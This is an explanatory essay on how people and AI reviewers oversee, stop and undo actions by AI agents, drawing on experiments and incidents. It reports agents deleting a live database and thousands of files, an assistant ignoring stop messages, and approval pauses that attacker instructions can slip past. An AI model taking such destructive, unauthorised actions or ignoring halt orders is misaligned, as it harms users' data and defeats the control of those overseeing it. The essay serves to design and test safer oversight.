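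It is unclear whether asking reviewers questions about an agent's plan helps them catch errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people asked the what-if question, but not significantly less often than people asked nothing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half of those in the group with no questions. The researchers describe these seemingly conflicting analyses as consistent, so one of them may have the outcome coded backwards.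 Until somebody resolves this, the experiment doesn't support adding such questions to an agent's interface.

A more specific prediction might work better for the delete command. Before the prompt shows the row count, the engineer could enter how many rows she expects the command to delete. If she enters 3,000 and the screen then shows 212,000, she has to explain the difference to herself. None of these experiments tested this approach. It would suit only the most dangerous actions, as would typing the database's name.

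### What a passing check leaves out

Reviewers also misjudge evidence by reading too much into it. The gym's billing program ignores refunds, but the message "All tests passed" is still true because no test included a refund. The message would be more useful if it specified that the tests covered ordinary and cancelled charges but not refunds. The engineer would then know what to try. Knowing what to try was the main difficulty for participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

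When another AI system does the checking, its verdict alone can mislead people. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for a planted bug in each of several short functions. One function used the wrong method to calculate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the function correct. Someone who read only the verdict would think the reviewer had confirmed the method.

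One participant in the Magentic-UI studies preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs suggested unjustified confidence. Another pointed out that users could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

However, a list of gaps can include only those its writer knows about. An agent that never considered refunds will not report that it left them untested. Software can avoid part of this problem by comparing the user's original requirements with the tests and listing every requirement that no test covers. The effect of such lists on reviewers is still uncertain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written code, includes validation logs among the kinds of evidence that researchers have yet to test. In the last Magentic-UI study, the interface marked unknown requirements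 with a question mark, but people still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

### Sending cases to specialists

Some reviewers lack knowledge that no display can supply in a few seconds, like the code reviewers who could not find the unchecked quantity even after a warning. A specialist might have found it, but specialists also have gaps in their knowledge, as most of the security professionals did with the out-of-bounds write.

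Deciding which cases to send is hard, and AI advice can make it harder if the decision depends on reviewers admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to only 7%.

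Suppose reviewers misjudge 50 problems that a specialist would judge correctly 90% of the time. If the reviewers ask for help with a fifth of them, the specialist corrects 9. In the programming experiment, people were less than confident about roughly a fifth of the defects they missed. If a rule instead referred cases by subject, such as every change to a live database or to how passwords are stored, the specialist might see 80% of the problems and correct 36. The rule would also refer many sound cases, so the specialist needs time to read them properly. It can't depend on the reviewer recognising the subject, because the engineer who mistakes `orders-main` for a test server wouldn't refer the change.

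### An AI system as the second reviewer

Specialists are scarce, so many teams now add an AI reviewer instead. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the human reviewer. The researchers planted problems in short programs, including bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews without an earlier review to work from, and a third starting from comments by GPT-4, then a leading model. For the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted problem and were told that an AI had written it.

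Developers who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the problems it had raised. The AI reviews had identified 42% of the planted problems on average, yet the finished reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as reviews by developers working alone. The AI's comments seem to have replaced part of the developers' own search, since developers who started from them commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. The developers who started from AI reviews reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

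The AI reviews saved no time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without AI and 56 with it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even developers given the ideal review took 57 minutes, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews at Meta also took longer when the tool showed reviewers AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking those too. Collapsing the fixes by default removed the delay.

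Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished her own. That should keep her search independent, but it adds work, and people may not like it. At a Swedish software company studied in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred to get the AI's review at the start rather than on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

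AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a better one leaves fewer errors for the person to find. Running more passes may also help. In an experiment in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), one AI pass found a planted defect in 14 of 24 attempts, and two blind passes found it in 22. But the 24 attempts were eight cases repeated three times each, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the repeats (p = 0.0625).

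### How often do both reviewers miss the same error?

A second reviewer helps more when they miss different errors from the first. Suppose a person misses 20% of errors and an AI reviewer misses 30%. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same error 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses these figures to argue that an AI system with mediocre accuracy can still make a laboratory much safer. The figures are a projection, and Radpour warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI.

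Among 100 errors, the AI misses 30 and the person 20. If the AI misses the difficult ones and she finds the same ones difficult, all 20 of her misses could be among its 30. The joint miss rate is then 20%, and the AI has added nothing. Intermediate cases follow from the correlation between the misses, r:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. If they are 20% and 30%, a correlation of 0.3 between misses gives a joint miss rate of 11.5%, nearly twice the 6% expected if misses were independent.

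The pair misses at most 20% only if the person keeps searching as well as she did alone. If she stops looking and approves whatever the AI approves, the pair misses the same 30% the AI misses, which is more than she would miss alone. The results from Tufano and colleagues look like a milder version of this. GPT-4 found about 42% of the planted problems and developers alone found about 50%, so independent reviews would together have found roughly 71%. Developers who saw the AI's comments first found 50%.

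People and AI sometimes miss different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of research papers noted that the AI had opened the papers' code and found errors there, which human reviewers would not normally do. Two AI reviewers are likely to miss more of the same things. Running the same model again can repeat a miss exactly, as the five identical verdicts on the rate calculation in *The Specification as Quality Gate* show. Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but in that paper's panel of four models, detection still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the subject and the model.

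A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can block an action and each blocks 5% of sound actions, together they block up to 10% of them. Letting the human reviewer overrule the AI reviewer reduces false alarms, but if she dismisses a correct warning, the harmful action still goes ahead.

To measure the overlap for its own agents, a company can give the same 100 seeded errors to the AI and to reviewers who can't see its comments, then count how many both miss. It can then repeat the test with similar errors and reviewers who see the comments first. If the number both miss rises from, say, 8 to 18, the company should try showing the comments later in the review before paying for a better model.

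## What helps reviewers stop or undo an action?

An engineer who realises that a command is deleting live orders still has to stop it before it finishes. She succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(judge) + t(act) < T

where T is the time from the first visible sign of the action until it takes effect.

In the PocketOS incident, the database was gone nine seconds after the agent's request. A reviewer who needed four seconds to spot the deletion, eight to judge it (about as long as people took over one plainly worded prompt in Yan's experiment) and two to press Stop would have taken 14 seconds. Even if a perfect display had cut the first four seconds to zero, she would have been a second late. She actually had even less time, because stopping the agent would have helped only before it sent the request.

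Better displays are more useful when harm builds up gradually. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady pace of about 480 files a second, stopping the agent after 10 seconds instead of 14 would have reduced the loss from about 6,700 files to about 4,800.

Agents often leave people little time even when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic found in early 2026 that half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while one in a thousand ran for more than 40 minutes, a long time to watch closely. Reviewers can speed up only to a point, so most useful controls either increase T or make the action reversible.

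### Pausing before an irreversible step

Making the agent wait for approval gives the reviewer as much time as she needs, so she can stop harmful actions that would otherwise finish before anyone could react. The wait doesn't help if she approves without reading, and the software that enforces it can also fail.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step could still run during the pause. Suppose the ticket seller's agent decides to delete old orders and, in the same step, to email customers that their records are gone. The deletion waits for the engineer's approval, but the emails go out, and she can't recall them by refusing the deletion.

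When Khan ran real models in unmodified frameworks, an action got through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model planned the two actions side by side. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one after another, so the flaw did not appear, but an attacker's instructions could trigger it reliably. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until somebody decides. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond per change. It works only if every action has to pass through it, and an action may wait overnight if the reviewer is away.

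Someone also has to decide which steps need a pause. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls where the stakes are higher, the action is harder to reverse and the agent has more freedom. But reversibility is hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from harmless reading to irreversible effects, and put 115 in the last class. They could compare their labels with developers' hints for 481 of the tools, and 118 differed. When Sufi later rated a sample with AI help, the new ratings matched the original ones for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the other new ratings were more severe.

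Sorting by reversibility also didn't reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. Their rules covered all 29 attacks and the simpler rule covered 18, but the whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak out.

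### Permissions that rule the action out

Narrow permissions can stop a harmful action without the reviewer having to react. If the ticket seller's agent had been given a password that worked only on the test copy, the misdirected command would have produced an error message.

The PocketOS agent had very broad permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the cloud provider, Railway, offered access tokens limited to one project, but the token on the developer's machine covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

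Narrow permissions often fail because they take effort to set up, while a broad permission never gets in the way. They also fail when the agent finds someone else's credentials or when its job requires the dangerous permission. For example, an agent assigned to clear old records from the live database must be able to delete from it. Railway lets administrators disable some actions for other staff, but when Abdelwahab wrote, the two available restrictions covered public web addresses and network connections, not deletion.

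The evidence for narrow permissions comes mainly from incidents rather than trials, but it is still fairly convincing. If the token had lacked permission to delete the PocketOS volume, the deletion request would have failed, whatever the agent had concluded.

### A stop command that bypasses the conversation

Summer Yue's messages did not stop the assistant that was deleting her email, so she killed its processes, which worked because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

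A company can measure how much its agents' compliance with a halt order depends on the channel used to send it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers gave an agent a job that took several commands on a server. They sent a halt order after the first or second command, either as a chat message or through another channel, and counted how many more commands the agent ran. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are much older than today's agents, so a company would need to repeat the test with its own agents.

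A stop button outside the conversation can fail too. In several of the frameworks Khan tested, an action could still take effect after the user saw that the run was cancelled, because a tool kept working in the background. Time limits had the same problem. One framework didn't let developers set a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least warned them in advance.

A dependable stop therefore has to cut off the agent's access to the outside world as well as end its run. For the ticket seller, that means blocking the agent's connection and cancelling any command the database has already started. A sudden stop can also leave a job half done, for instance with customers refunded but their tickets still valid, so somebody has to check what was left unfinished.

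The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that browser agents ran with high autonomy and gave people limited ways to intervene during a task.

### Delays and staged changes

A delay increases T directly. Railway's undo period gives a user 48 hours to notice a deletion instead of nine seconds. Railway also lets users collect changes in a list and inspect them before any take effect. Abdelwahab describes the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

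When PocketOS lost its database, the delay did not yet cover requests from software. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume the same way, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent. An organisation that adds a delay should check that the delay covers the routes agents use, which may differ from the ones people use.

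Someone also has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion at six on Friday evening becomes permanent at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. The delay helps most if the service stops using the data at once, because missing orders then cause complaints while the company can still restore them. Delay is unsuitable for actions that must happen immediately to be useful, such as blocking a stolen card.

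### Backups and the limits of undo

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it along with the original. Railway's deletion command also removed PocketOS's backups from view. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and recovered the data, but PocketOS could not do this itself.

Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for fully undoing an action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the user must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition. Emailing raw invoices to an auditor fails the third, and restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure.

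Restoring a saved copy can also erase newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file erased whatever another writer had added after the agent's edit. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. If the ticket seller restores last night's backup at noon, the 212,000 old orders return, but this morning's sales disappear unless somebody saves them first.

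Returning the agent itself to an earlier point may not be enough to fix a failed run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and concluded that this would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it. An AI model made these judgements by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents to check them. The paper also cites research showing that a restored agent can repeat an action it has already completed, including a payment.

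### More choices than yes or no

Refusing an action stops it but doesn't correct the mistake that led to it. In 34 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, part of the system responded to the problem, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully corrected the underlying error. If the engineer only presses Deny, the agent still mistakes `orders-main` for the test database and may well try again with a script.

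She would do better to edit the command to point at the test copy, and tell the agent which database is which. She could also narrow the action by letting the agent delete only one day's records and checking the result, or defer it until the colleague who changed the configuration file is back from lunch. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a test of how agents handle interruptions, likewise assumes that people want to inspect partial results, correct errors and revise their goals while an agent works.

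The extra choices also make it cheaper to act on a vague suspicion. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through and C the cost of refusing a sound one. Refusing is worthwhile on average if

p > C / (C + H)

If losing the orders would cost $50,000 and a wrong refusal costs $500 in lost work, the engineer should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 1%. If she can instead settle the question with a row count that takes a minute of her time, worth $2, she should run it when the chance of harm is above 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If she could only approve or refuse, she would have approved most of the actions between those two thresholds.

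Cursor reports that its coding agent can often find a narrower way to continue when an AI checker blocks an action and explains why. Only about 7% of chats with this checker on interrupted the user. This doesn't show that the narrower actions were safe, and an edited command is a new action that somebody has to check.

### A hard stop in two hospitals

Some alerts leave no easy way to continue. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial they published with colleagues in 2010. It concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin.

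Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part. For half of them, the computer blocked any order that would have combined the drugs and displayed an alert calling the combination "completely prohibited" except in urgent cases. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospitals' existing practice.

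The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the group with the block, compared with 20 of 148 cases (14%) in the other group. The block was most effective in the first three months and gradually became less effective, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had not received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient did not get it preventively, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. According to Penn Medicine, none was harmed as a result. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

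At the comparison group's rate, the 194 alerts would have led to about 26 desirable responses. The block therefore produced roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. These figures don't show whether the block was worth having, because the trial counted orders rather than bleeds, and some of the abandoned orders may have been for patients who needed the drug. Strom and Schinnar also say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

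This trial is unusual among studies of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. In another exception, infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

For AI agents, the case for a hard stop depends on what happens if the action is late. Deleting old orders can wait until Monday, so a block that only a second person can lift does the ticket seller almost no harm. Disconnecting a hacked server is urgent, like giving an antibiotic to a patient who needs it today. A block on an urgent action needs a quick way round it, but offering one may not be enough, since two patients in the trial waited three days even though clinicians could phone the pharmacy.

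### Does the intervention rescue the run?

Stopping an agent at the right moment doesn't guarantee that the task will turn out well. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) presents a way to measure whether an intervention helps. The supervisors it tested were AI models, not people.

Small AI agents did office work for an imaginary online shop, such as refunding late deliveries. Because the shop was a simulation, the researchers could restore it to exactly how it was before any step. They replaced the agent's action at that step with the supervisor's, let the same agent continue five times and counted the successes. Then they did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The difference is the effect of the intervention:

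effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts after the correction and in one of five without it, the correction's effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Without the placebo for comparison, the supervisor would get credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

In the live version, the simulation paused before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. Supervisors could intervene once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

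| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect in failing runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, so counting interventions would have made them all look nearly perfect, but even the best supervisor raised the success rate by less than half.

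GPT-6.1 Sol did much better when it saw the whole run afterwards and knew the run had failed, with an effect of 45.2 points on the same failures. During live runs it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or look up an order. That left the later decision to the agent, which could make the same mistake again. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference, so it is uncertain how general this is. An organisation still shouldn't assume that its best auditor is also its best live reviewer.

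A correction can also make the outcome worse. In one of the after-the-fact reviews, a model changed the amount of a refund. The agent then failed all five attempts, whereas it had succeeded in three of five with its original action.

Canale and Soulis charged supervisors 5 points for each interruption. Most of the runs were heading for failure, which made the charge easy to earn back. If only 1 run in 100 were failing, Gemini 3.8 Flash would gain about 46 points over the 100 runs and pay about 44 for interruptions, most of them false alarms. (This ignores any effect on runs that were already going well, and the false-alarm rate comes from only 25 runs.)

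With human reviewers, the same method could show how much each kind of control adds. One group could only approve or refuse an action, another could also edit it, and a third could edit it under time pressure. Comparing the first two groups would show how much editing helps, and comparing the last two would show how much time pressure hurts. The researchers would need a rule for what the agent does after a refusal. They would also need a simulation, because they couldn't reset a real situation once, for example, a customer had read an email.

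### Who may stop the work, and who pays for a false alarm?

The threshold formula gives a different result if the reviewer considers only the consequences for herself. Suppose a wrong refusal takes up an hour of the engineer's evening, and she would give up three hours to avoid the trouble she would be in if the orders vanished. Her personal threshold is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, while the company's is about 1%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the command is harmful, approving it is reasonable for her but bad for the company.

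The company can reduce the gap by taking on the burden of false alarms itself. It could extend the deadline when a reviewer stops a job, have someone else write the report, and leave refusals that were reasonable but mistaken out of her performance review. It can also make the dangerous choice take more work than the safe one. The hospital trial is some evidence that this changes behaviour. In the comparison group, the pharmacist had to phone the clinician to object, while in the other group the clinician usually had to phone the pharmacist to go ahead. But the computer's alert was also more strongly worded and appeared at once, so the extra effort may explain only part of the difference.

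Rewards may help less. In the experiment on whether people with AI advice would say "I don't know", paying for accuracy made only a small difference. There is little evidence on incentives for people who review AI agents, but a company could collect its own by varying who has to write the report and measuring how many deliberately planted errors get past reviewers.

A reviewer may also want to stop the work but lack the authority. In the Philadelphia trial, a board that was not running the study had the power to stop it. The board had insisted on monthly monitoring before the trial began, so it learned of the delays while it could still act on them. Users who review their own agents have nobody in that position.

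A company also has authority only over its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that who can use a control depends on who governs the agents involved. If the ticket seller's agent has already sent refund instructions to a payment company's agent, stopping the seller's agent does not stop the payment company's. The two companies have to agree in advance on who can halt a payment and whom to call.

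A drill can show whether this authority exists in practice. A manager starts a harmless agent job without warning, asks whoever is on duty to stop it, and records when the last action takes effect. If the person on duty first has to find somebody with the right password, the time spent searching counts towards t(act).
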